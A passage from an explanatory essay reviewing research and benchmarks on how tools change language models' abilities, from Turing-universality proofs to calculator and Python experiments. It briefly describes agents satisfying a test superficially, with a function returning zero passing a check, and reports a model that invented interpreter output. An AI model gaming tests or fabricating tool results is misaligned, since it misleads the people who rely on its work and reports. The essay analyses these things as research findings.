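steps. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 steps, each requiring the model to generate output. A move to the left takes only 2n, or 200. Schuurmans and colleagues wanted to show that the simulation was possible, and a different construction might be faster. Still, this one gives an idea of what a memory that can be read and changed at any point is worth.

Reliability is a separate problem. Both proofs need every step to be exactly right, which is why the researchers checked every rule at temperature zero. An ordinary chain of thought has no such check. A model that made a random error once in a million steps would have about a 38% chance of getting through the 980,400 steps needed for a single move of the head without an error.

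Universality also does not give a model the ability to decide what to compute. A universal machine runs whatever program is on its tape, and somebody has to write it. In both papers, the researchers designed the prompts and the model only followed the rules. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it, can simulate any Turing machine when it generates text in the same way. Nobody would expect such a table to plan a journey or solve an unfamiliar problem. Since the table and a large language model are both universal, universality is no evidence for premise 2, the ability to choose and combine suitable tools.

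### Storing facts or looking them up

Even a model that can perform any computation cannot work out where a stranger was born by reasoning alone. It must have the fact in its weights or context, or look it up. Researchers have therefore asked how large a model must be to store facts, and how much smaller it can be if it uses a tool.

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) estimate how much a tool can reduce the memorisation that small language models need to check solutions to problems. In their example, the model judges whether a + b = c is true, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to M − 1. There are about 2M³ combinations of a, b and c, or about two billion when M is 1,000. They measure memorisation by mutual information, here the number of bits that the trained weights reveal about the particular examples used in training. They argue that near-perfect accuracy without a tool requires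 an amount of memorisation that grows at least in proportion to M³, and that none is required when a tool does the checking.

The zero follows from their assumptions that the tool always gives the right verdict and the model always uses it properly. The training examples then have no effect on the answers, so the weights need not contain any information about those examples. The weights still have to encode how to call the tool, but that doesn't depend on which sums appeared in training.

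The M³ figure is much harder to defend. Anyone who has learned to carry digits can check a sum without memorising it, and so can a network whose weights carry out the same procedure. Those weights need not depend on the particular training examples, so the required memorisation would be zero even without a tool. Kang and colleagues take their lower bound from a general theorem about memorising training data. The bound makes sense here only for a learner that treats every sum as an unrelated fact, though they do describe their setting as simplified and idealised.

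Their own experiment also suggests that a model can learn a procedure for addition. They asked two versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, to check sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. For each length, they used 500 sums with correct answers and 500 with answers that were wrong by no more than 5%. The version with about one billion weights became much less accurate as the sums grew longer, while the one with about three billion stayed stable. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten three-digit numbers, so neither model could have stored all the answers, and the larger one must have learned some way of calculating. When the smaller model wrote code for an interpreter instead, most of its decline disappeared. The tool made up for a procedure that the small model carried out badly, which is a different benefit from saving memory.

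Facts about people are a better example, because no procedure will produce them. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) defines a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". It compares models that store such facts in their weights with models that learn to query a database.

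Their lower bound for storage comes from counting. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. There must therefore be at least as many settings as there are possible sets of facts. Let |N| be the number of names and |V_a| the number of values that attribute a can take. Then

P ≥ (|N| / b) × Σ_a log₂|V_a|,

where the sum runs over all the attributes. The number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of names.

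In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, each person has a birthplace with 7 possible values, a birth date with 16,800, an address with 213 and an occupation with 100. Multiplying these gives about 2.5 billion combinations, so recording one person's four facts takes about 31.2 bits. The researchers cite evidence that language models store about 2 bits per weight in practice. At that rate, a model needs about 16 weights per person, or around 125 billion for eight billion people. The small models they trained from scratch needed roughly twice as many weights per person, about 8 per fact, to recall 95% of the facts.

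With a database, the number of weights no longer depends on how many people there are. With the same four attributes, a network of the same size could answer questions about a village or the whole world. The proof describes a network that can answer "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" It identifies from the wording that the question is about a birthplace, writes `FIND birthplace FOR` and copies the name from the question, which requires no knowledge of the person. When the database returns "Germany", the network copies that into its answer. The network needs at most eight transformer blocks, the repeated layers that make up a language model, and its total number of weights grows at most with the square of the number of attributes.

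The facts still take up space in the database, but storage there is cheap, and somebody can correct an entry without retraining the model. The proof assumes that the database is right and that questions follow fixed templates. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The lower bound also describes a worst case in which every combination of facts is possible. Real facts are often related. For example, a person's birthplace makes some addresses more likely than others. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Odonnat (2026) reported that models needed fewer weights to recall the same number of facts when the facts were more closely correlated. According to Houliston and colleagues, the required size still grows in proportion to the number of facts after accounting for the overlap between them.

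Their experiments also show that a model given a tool can fail to learn a general skill. The researchers trained small networks to query a database, then tested them on databases they had not seen. Networks trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts mostly memorised them, and on new databases they did worse than a system that gave the same answer to every question. Above about 1,000 facts, the networks learned to write queries that also worked on new databases, and the number of weights they needed stopped growing.

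## Why do repeated tool calls add more than a single call?

One database query can answer a question about someone's birthplace in a word or two, but tasks such as sorting a long list or correcting a large program have much longer answers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, proves that some models cannot do such tasks with a single tool call, however long they reason, but that repeated calls can be enough.

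The theorems concern models with a fixed amount of memory. Most current language models are transformers, which can look back at all the text in the context, so their memory grows with the text. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it after every token. Long texts therefore take less computation to process, but the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

### Answers too long to remember

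Malach and colleagues call a task long-form if the number of answers it can plausibly have keeps growing with the size of the problem. Let D_n be the distribution of problems of size n, f the function that gives the correct answer, and α a number between 0 and 1. Then supp_α(f(D_n)) is the size of the smallest set of answers that together have a probability of at least α, and the task is long-form if

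supp_α(f(D_n)) → ∞ as n → ∞.

Adding two random n-digit numbers qualifies, because each extra digit makes about ten times as many sums possible. A yes-or-no question about a text has only two possible answers however long the text gets, so it doesn't qualify.

We can prove that fixed memory fails by counting the answers a model can give. Suppose a model has 20 bits of memory, which can be in 1,048,576 states. If it always picks the most probable token, its state when it begins answering determines the whole answer, so it can give at most 1,048,576 different answers. Two seven-digit numbers have about 18 million possible sums, and even the most common comes up only about once in nine million problems. The model can therefore be right at most 12% of the time, and for eight-digit numbers the limit is about 1%. Picking tokens at random doesn't help, because each state still has a single best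 guess.

A longer chain of thought doesn't change the count, because it ends in one of the same states. A single call to a calculator doesn't change it either. The calculator may return every digit of the sum, but the model has to take them all into its memory before it writes them out. The result for a single call depends on the rule that the model must write the answer itself. Without that rule, an agent with a command line could sort a million-line file in one call and leave the sorted file on the disk.

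In the interactive setting, the model can make as many calls as it needs and write parts of the answer between them. The tool in the proof is an external memory that works like a Turing machine's tape. The previous section explained that a model with such a memory can simulate any Turing machine. Malach and colleagues show that a simple learner can also copy the machine's table of rules from step-by-step records of it solving the task. Once the training problems are large enough to include all but the rarest combinations of state and symbol, the same table works on larger problems, with an error rate below any chosen level. The model then reads the answer from the tape and writes it out one symbol at a time, so the whole answer never has to fit in the model's own memory.

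Long addition shows why short examples can be enough. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations. A set of five-digit sums can include all of them, and a 1,000-digit sum only repeats them.

The theorem covers any task a Turing machine can eventually finish, but somebody must already know a procedure for the task and write out its steps as training data. The theorem therefore does not show that a model with tools can discover a procedure for itself. The learner in the proof also works by matching strings, which is not how developers train neural networks.

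To test addition, Malach and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and gave them two pointers into the text of the problem. The model moves a pointer to the last digit of each number, reads both digits, writes down their sum and the carry, and moves the pointers left. The training numbers had at most five digits. Mamba (a state space model) and an LSTM (an older type of network with fixed memory) then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A Mamba model trained to make a single call to a calculator was also perfect on five-digit numbers but had little or no success with longer ones. Another Mamba model had to predict the results of its pointer commands instead of receiving them, and it did poorly even on five digits.

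The calculator version probably failed because it never learned to copy numbers longer than those in its training. The counting argument does not explain the failure. The LSTM's memory consists of 12,288 numbers, which even at 16 bits each can distinguish sums of up to about 59,000 digits, so 1,000-digit sums are far below the theorem's limit for such a network. Repeated calls don't guarantee success either. A transformer that could look back only 512 tokens, which counts as a fixed-memory model, also had the pointers. After training to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by a single digit, it was right 25% of the time at 13 digits, while Mamba was still perfect at 1,000.

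The researchers also tried a more realistic task, repairing a program in which a variable had to pass through a chain of files. They trained Mamba and a transformer of the same size on programs of up to 16 files. Some versions imitated an agent that printed every file and then wrote all the changes at once. Others imitated an agent that ran the program, edited up to three files and ran it again. On larger programs, Mamba stayed much more accurate than the transformer if it had learned to edit and rerun repeatedly, but failed if it had learned to make all the changes at once. The transformer did better on small programs.

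The theorem does not cover ordinary transformers, because their memory grows with the text, but in practice the context window limits that growth. The counting argument then applies again, but it rules out only answers that contain more information than the window can hold, which few tasks require. Tasks more often exceed the window because of the material an agent has to read and the drafts it produces.

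Files let a model revise its work over repeated tool calls. *Infinite Tool Use* (Müller, 2025), a speculative essay with no experiments, proposes that models should work entirely through tools and keep the state of their work in them. A model that only writes forwards leaves every mistake in its context, whereas a model with a text editor can correct a sentence, delete a paragraph or reread its notes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, points out that an external store can grow without limit, but finding the right entry gets harder as irrelevant and outdated ones pile up. It cites a memory test in which later information revised earlier facts, and seven systems averaged 27.9%.

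### Catching errors before they spread

Malach and colleagues had less success with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one rod to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 12 disks, the written solution takes more than 385,000 tokens, and one wrong token makes it incorrect. Their Mamba models got at least 99.75% of the tokens right, but even the best model from ten training runs solved only 49% of the puzzles.

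Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the standard formula for such failures. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, then t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. Now suppose that a check after every step catches and repairs nine errors in ten. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%. The number of steps that can be completed with probability s is

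H = ln(s) / ln(p),

so the longest task with at least an even chance of success grows from about 69 steps to 693. An agent that makes repeated calls can run such checks, because it can test a piece of work and read the result before building on it.

Repairing nine errors in ten is hard for a model with no outside help. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step and producing a correct solution. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the weakest of the three models in that study corrected 26.8% of its own errors on school mathematics problems. The strongest corrected only 16.7%, possibly because it made fewer errors and those were harder to fix. A 16.7% repair rate would raise the chance of completing the 100 steps from 37% to only 43%. The survey finds better results when a model gets outside feedback, such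 as that from a compiler or an automatic test.

A check can also do harm. Suppose the check that repairs nine errors in ten also flags 1% of correct steps as wrong, and the model spoils half of those steps while trying to fix them. The failure rate per step is then about 0.6%, and the chance of completing 100 steps drops from 90% to 55%.

Repetition can correct errors even without a separate tool. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used a small OpenAI model to complete all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. The software kept collecting answers until one led by three votes. If a single answer is wrong once in 1,000 times and errors are independent,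 a wrong answer wins the vote only about once in a billion times.

This took over three million calls to the model, while a Python program of a few lines can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how reliably models can carry out long sequences of steps. For premise 1, this means that a model can sometimes make up for the lack of a tool, but only with far more computation. Voting also depends on errors being scattered. One move needed 18 rounds of voting because the model kept getting it wrong. If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one at some step, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. To reduce this risk, the researchers discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to contain the same mistakes.

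Errors can also lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake. When the researchers inserted more wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models did worse on later turns. If one error makes the next more likely, catching it early helps more than the simple formula implies. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before each answer did not, so it may affect current agents less.

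It is harder to tell whether failure becomes more or less likely as real work goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on a set of mostly software tasks roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that rule, an agent that can do half of all one-day tasks can do a quarter of two-day tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. He has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths are not enough to tell whether it does.

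Suppose half of the tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 10% risk. An agent then completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, although it is constant for every task. Zhao tries to distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk by comparing repeated runs of the same task. In one version of the data, the risk for five leading models appeared to rise, but in a newer version the result depended on how the human working times were obtained.

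Feedback also has to change what the agent does next. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, these figures do not show how often agents notice a problem and recover. The annotations are also one model's judgement.

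Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent handled such evidence badly. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back. An error that changes something outside the agent has to be repaired separately, and a sent email or a completed payment may be impossible to undo.

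### Combining tools and making new ones

Repeated calls also let an agent combine its tools in many different orders. With five tools and ten calls, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences, before counting the different arguments each call could have.

This number counts all possible sequences of tool calls, and most of them are useless. An agent gains nothing by paying for a pizza ten times or by sending a report before writing it. If only one sequence works, an agent that chooses tools at random will find it on average once in 9,765,625 attempts, while an agent that picks the right tool 90% of the time at each step will find it in 35% of attempts. Both agents have the same tools, so the difference comes entirely from the model's skill at choosing, which is premise 2. If the order of the steps is known in advance, a short program can run all ten in a single call. The model needs separate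 calls when it must interpret a result before deciding what to do next.

An agent with a general-purpose tool can also make new tools. Suppose an agent has to check that the amounts on 300 invoices add up. If it has only a calculator, it must copy the numbers from each invoice into a call. With a 99% chance of copying each invoice correctly, it has about a 5% chance of copying all 300 without an error. If it has a command line, it can write a program that reads an invoice and checks the total, test the program on a few invoices, correct it, run it on all 300 and save it for next month. Copying errors no longer build up, but a fault in the program can affect every invoice.

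Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, kept a library of the programs it wrote so that it could reuse them in later tasks. *The Horizon Gap* notes that this approach needs a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded, because the library gets worse as it grows if it includes failed programs that look correct. An agent with a command line can make tools that nobody supplied in advance, which is a strong reason to expect the broad gains in reading (c). But the model still has to recognise which program would help and write it correctly.

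### Trial and error with a clear test

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed that if someone can reduce a problem to one that a language model can solve with tools in a loop, inside a sealed-off sandbox, they can "brute force that problem". He reached this view after using a coding agent to experiment with assembly language, in which programmers write instructions close to those a processor carries out.

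The usual measure of this kind of search is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance, pass@50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. An agent with a perfect test can achieve this rate by returning the first attempt that passes, but an agent without a test has to choose one of the 50 at random, which still gives it a 5% chance. An agent may do better than 92% if error messages guide its next attempt, and it does worse if it keeps making the same mistake. More attempts do not help if it has no chance of finding the solution.

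The test has to reject nearly all wrong answers, because a long search also gives them many chances to pass. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Wrong attempts are 19 times as common as correct ones, so nearly half of the attempts that pass are wrong. A wrong attempt can pass by accident, or because the agent found a way to satisfy the test without doing the job. In the earlier repair example, the test only required the average of an empty list to be zero, so a function that returned zero for every list would also have passed. More tests would catch this trick, but *The Horizon Gap* warns that longer tasks offer more ways to satisfy a check superficially.

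Willison writes that the challenge then becomes finding suitable problems, setting up the sandbox and tools, and defining success, which still takes considerable skill. Part of an agent's success may therefore come from the person who wrote the test. Many problems have no such test. A program can confirm that a letter is under 300 words, but not that it will comfort a grieving friend, and the result of a business decision may take years to appear. An agent can check only part of the pizza order. It can confirm that the payment went through and the pizza arrived, but only the customer can judge whether it was the right pizza, and by then they have already paid.

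## How much does a simple tool add on hard problems?

The most direct test of reading (c) is to compare a model's scores on the same hard problems with and without a simple tool. The tool's effect is hard to isolate, because adding a tool often changes other things, such as how researchers train the model or how many tokens it can use.

### Olympiad problems with a Python interpreter

Besides proving theorems, Lin and Xu experimented on Qwen3-8B, an openly available Alibaba model with about 8 billion weights. They trained it on 10,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and let it run Python code as it worked. They compared it with the original Qwen3-8B, which could not run code and had no extra training. Both models could use up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

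Two of the tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students with 30 problems a year. The third, Omni-MATH-512, contains the 512 hardest problems from a larger olympiad collection that have answers a program can reliably check.

| Test | Attempts (k) | Pass@k without Python | Pass@k with Python | Gain in points |
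|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 15.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 16.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% | 10.0 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 15.4 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% | 13.7 |

On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python did about as well in one attempt as the text-only model did in eight, and about as well in eight attempts as the text-only model did in 256. We can't conclude much from the AIME about the gap at 256 attempts, because ten points on it is only three problems.

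Within 256 attempts, the model solved 79 of the 512 olympiad problems (15.4%) only with Python and nine (1.8%) only without it. Some of these differences are luck. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that it will fail in all 256. But luck should produce both kinds of result, so it can't explain a difference as large as 79 to nine. *Technical Report on Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2025) also found that running code significantly increased the range of problems a model could solve in repeated attempts.

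### How the model used code

Lin and Xu describe three ways the model used Python. In one, it reasons in text until it has turned the problem into something a program can search. Their example is a contest problem about a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ and the corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon can exist.

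In a circle of radius R, a side of length a spans an angle of 2 arcsin(a/2R) at the centre, and the angles of all the sides add up to a full turn, 2π. Writing x for a/(a + b) and dividing by two gives

m arcsin(x/2) + n arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π,

where x is between 0 and 1 but is not 1/2. The model derived this equation and saw that it might have no exact solution by algebra. It then wrote a short program to check all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program subtracts π from the left side and looks at the sign near both ends of the range from 0 to 1/2, then does the same for the range from 1/2 to 1. If the sign changes within a range, the curve must cross zero there, so a solution exists. With m = 10 and n = 3, the value is about −1.57 near x = 0 and +0.14 near x = 1/2, so the pair counts. With m = n = 10, it is positive at every point checked, so the pair doesn't count. The program found 940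 pairs.

The contest's own solution, which Quantics Bank's *HMMT February 2022* reproduces, gets the same number without a computer. The left side of the equation is a convex function of x (its graph bends upwards), so it is highest at one of the two ends. It approaches nπ/6 at one end and mπ/6 at the other. If one of m and n is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, the curve starts on one side of π and finishes on the other. A few more lines rule out every other pair, which leaves 2 × 5 × 94 = 940. The program replaced the insight about convexity with 10,000 routine checks. A text-only model could have found the convexity argument, so the problem doesn't strictly require an interpreter.

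Both solutions miss ten pairs because the equation holds only if the centre of the circle lies inside the polygon. A triangle with sides of about 1.97, 1 and 1 fits on a circle of radius 2.97 with the centre outside it, so the pair (1, 2) should count. The pairs (1, 3) to (1, 6) and the reverse of all five should also count, which makes the correct total 950 rather than 940. The interpreter correctly solved the equation it was given. An automatic check would accept 940 because the contest's answer has the same mistake.

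The model also used Python for experiments. One problem asks for the largest number λ such that, for any positive coefficients, at least one of two related cubic equations has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model worked out a simple case by hand and got √3, then used Python to find the roots for several other choices of coefficients. The ratios were all larger, which supported √3. It then wrote what Lin and Xu call a rigorous proof, claiming that |b|/|a| is at least √3 for every root that is not a real number. This is false, because the equation z³ + 3z² + 3.25z + 1.25 = 0 has the required form and its roots −1 ± 0.5i have a ratio of only 0.5. The counterexample refutes the proof but not the answer, since the problem requires only one of the two equations to have a suitable root. A test that checks only final answers would not detect the error in the proof.

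In the third kind of use, the model already knows how to solve the problem and uses Python for the arithmetic. For a problem about a triangle and its circumscribed circle, it chose coordinates for the corners and had the interpreter do the long vector calculations. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) makes a simpler distinction between using code as a calculator and turning the whole problem into a program.

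Using Python earlier and more often did not measurably change the model's accuracy. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage earlier use of code, the average number of rounds of code per AIME 2025 problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the model first ran code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000.

### Problems that look unsuited to code

The experiment's strongest evidence for reading (c) comes from problems on which an interpreter should be of little use. Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate every problem in Omni-MATH-512 from 1 (fundamentally abstract and not solvable by computation) to 5 (directly solvable with a textbook algorithm). Python helped most on the problems with high ratings, but even on problems rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python solved about 9 percentage points more within 256 attempts than the model without it.

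If the ratings are right, a program that only executes code helped with problems that depend mainly on mathematical ideas. But the ratings are the judgement of one language model, Gemini, which saw the idea behind a solution as well as the problem. It may have rated the intended solution rather than the easiest one for someone with a computer. A rater who saw the convexity argument could reasonably call the polygon problem abstract, even though a short program solves it.

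The choice of problems also favors the interpreter. Omni-MATH-512 includes only problems with an answer that a program can check, so a model can try small cases, notice a pattern and guess the answer, and only one of its 256 attempts has to be right. This excludes problems that ask for a proof, which Gemini's instructions gave as an example of the lowest rating. The 9 points are therefore better evidence that code helps a model find answers by unintended routes than that it helps with abstract reasoning in general.

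### How much of the gain came from training?

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the model with Python also had extra training on 10,000 problems, while the text-only model did not. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version on the same problems with the same algorithm, which is the right control. But they report its test results only as a curve of accuracy on AIME 2025 during training and leave it out of the table, so the table's comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from the extra training.

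Training probably does not explain all of the gain. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning improved a text-only model's score on a single attempt, but the original model did better when both had many attempts. If that applies here, the untrained model is harder to beat at 256 attempts than a trained text-only model would be, so the 13.7-point gain there is more trustworthy than the 15.4-point gain on a single attempt. Other experiments that used reinforcement learning to train both the tool-using and text-only versions have also found gains of more than ten points on the AIME.

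*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a rough idea of what training can add when the tools stay the same. Its agents answered questions that required looking things up. In one category, reinforcement learning raised the share of questions the agent could solve within 64 attempts from 77% to 81%, while training by imitation lowered it to 73%. These tasks are quite different from olympiad problems, so the figures cannot be used to correct Lin and Xu's results.

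Training a model with a tool and then testing it with the tool switched off can exaggerate the gain from the tool, because the training may have damaged the model's ability to work without it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model trained only on examples with code execution. When asked, without an interpreter, for the smallest positive integer that cannot be written as a sum of 7,263 powers of two, each with a plus or minus sign, the model wrote Python programs anyway. It invented their output and reasoned from the invented results until its text became meaningless repetition. The paper recommends mixing text-only examples into the training to prevent this.

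### Large gains on facts, weak gains in mathematics

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on six sets of 500 questions, with and without tools (search and Python). Two of the models, SearchR1 and Tool-Star, had special training in tool use, and the others were general models from Alibaba and OpenAI.

Tools raised scores the most on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the average gain was 25.9 percentage points. One question asks when the Filipino politician Sara Duterte resigned from her party, and a single search returned the date. With tools, OpenAI's GPT-4o improved from 42.4% to 73.2%, and Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Lin and Xu's model, improved from 5.8% to 45.0%. The average gain was only 4.1 points on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several articles.

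The SimpleQA gains are large, but search engines are built to find published facts. So the gains support premise 1, that models lack facts tools can supply, more than they support the broad gain in reading (c).

With tools, average scores fell by 0.6 points on Omni-MATH and slightly on two easier mathematics sets. In 2023, the calculator in *Toolformer* nearly tripled its model's score on short arithmetic problems. But a calculator can't add much for the six general models that Li and colleagues tested on GSM8K, a similar set. All six solved about 90% or more without tools, even though the researchers had selected the questions that a small model found hardest.

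The Omni-MATH result is weaker evidence about Python's effect than it seems, because several models hardly used it. GPT-5.4 ran Python only about 15 times across all 3,000 questions, so misleading output from the interpreter can hardly explain its drop from 68.4% to 60.0% on Omni-MATH. Qwen3-4B gained 5 points on Omni-MATH but made only about 39 Python calls across all six sets. Its gain more likely came from a higher token limit, which was 4,096 in the tests with tools and 2,048 in the tests without them.

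Only three of the models ran Python about once or more per mathematics problem, and they did not improve consistently on Omni-MATH either. With tools, GPT-4o stayed at 17.4%, Tool-Star fell from 19.0% to 15.2%, and SearchR1 rose from 11.4% to 14.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that running code helps only if the model can turn the problem into a correct program. Lin and Xu's model had trained on thousands of problems with the interpreter and could use four times as many tokens. The contrast suggests that an interpreter helps little unless the model can work out when to use it and what to compute, which makes premise 2 as important as access to the tool.

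### Frontier models with and without tools

Specialists in hundreds of fields contributed the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Developers sometimes test frontier models on it both with and without tools, and two models from April 2026 have both scores.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 54.7% | 7.8 |

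All four figures are Anthropic's own. A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives both scores for Mythos Preview. AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, labels the higher Opus 4.7 score "with tools". The lower score comes from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which does not label the test conditions, so the Opus 4.7 comparison is less certain. Other apparent pairs mix different models. For example, the same two lists have GPT-5.5 at 41.4% with a chain of thought and GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2% with tools, so tools may account for only part of that 15.8-point gap.

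In the test with tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages, run code and call tools from within its code. The harness also shortened the context every 50,000 tokens, which let the model use up to three million tokens in total. This setup is more complex than a simple tool. The gain of 7.9 points, or about 200 questions, is for all of it together, so we can't tell from this result how much search or code would add alone.

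The amount of reasoning can matter more than the tools. According to All Things How, a technology website, Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% at the lowest effort setting, 55.4% at the second-highest and 54.7% at the highest. These are probably scores with tools, because the last one matches the figure in the table. If so, changing the effort setting shifted the score by up to 12.4 points, while the tools added 7.8. At the lowest setting, the model also did worse with tools than the 46.9% it apparently scored without them.

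A model with web access might also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked Mythos Preview from known web pages that discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, then read all the transcripts and flagged any in which Mythos Preview seemed to have found an answer on such a page. Confirmed cases were marked wrong. Anthropic also published a list of blocked sources in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the technical report released with that model. These precautions probably removed most of the direct copying, but a blocklist covers only pages that someone has noticed, and the language model that did the first check could have missed cases.

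Mythos Preview could still find an answer in an ordinary source, such as a research paper. This is a legitimate use of search, but the score with tools therefore partly measures skill at finding information. In another system card, Anthropic listed the exam under "Agentic search", together with tests of web research.

Newer Claude models have scored higher, but their results do not show how much the tools contribute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, reports scores with tools of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 74.2% for the later Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools. Neither source includes a score without tools, so the rise in Claude's scores could come from better models, better use of tools or both. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now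 lists the full exam as a legacy test, and the company's current index uses a version called HLE-Diamond.

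## When do tools make a model worse?

A tool can lower a model's score even when every result it returns is correct. The model has to read the tool's description, decide whether to call it, write the request correctly and fit the result into its reasoning, and any of these steps can go wrong. If the model could have solved the problem alone, the tool brings little benefit to offset these errors. Several experiments from 2026 were designed to measure this loss, mostly on grade-school mathematics.

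### The price of using a calculator

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on 500 math word problems from GSM8K. Each problem appeared in its original form and in four versions with irrelevant sentences added. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. An added sentence mentions that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

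To find out which part of tool use does the damage, the researchers added one part at a time. With plain reasoning, the model works through the problem in text. With the tool format only, it gets a prompt in the style of tool calling but has no tool. With a dummy calculator, it can make calls, but the replies contain nothing useful. With a working calculator, the replies are real. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had these results across all five versions:

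| Condition | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 90.7% | |
| Tool format only | 86.8% | −4.0 |
| Dummy calculator | 48.8% | −37.9 |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | +27.8 |

The changes add up to the difference between plain reasoning and a working calculator:

−4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1.

Zhang and colleagues call this loss a "tool-use tax" and attribute most of it to the procedure for making calls, since the biggest drop came with the dummy calculator. But that drop also includes the harm of a useless reply. The tool-use prompt requires the model to send all arithmetic to the calculator and do none itself. A model that follows the prompt gets no numbers back from the dummy, so it will probably fail even if it makes the call perfectly. The measured benefit of the working calculator then includes undoing this harm. Comparing the tool format alone with the working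 calculator is safer, and gives a loss of 10.2 points.

The plain prompt also makes the model write out its steps before it answers, while the tool prompt asks for the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards. Some of the 14.1 points may therefore come from losing the chain of thought.

On the original problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with plain reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator. That gap was wider than in any of the versions with distracting sentences added, so those sentences do not explain the loss.

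The calculator added few correct answers to those the model could get by plain reasoning. Across the 2,500 problems (500 in five versions), GPT-4.1-mini solved 55 with the calculator that it had missed with plain reasoning, and missed 408 that it had solved. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 780 problems that the model solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy. It had solved 744 of these, or 95.4%, with plain reasoning.

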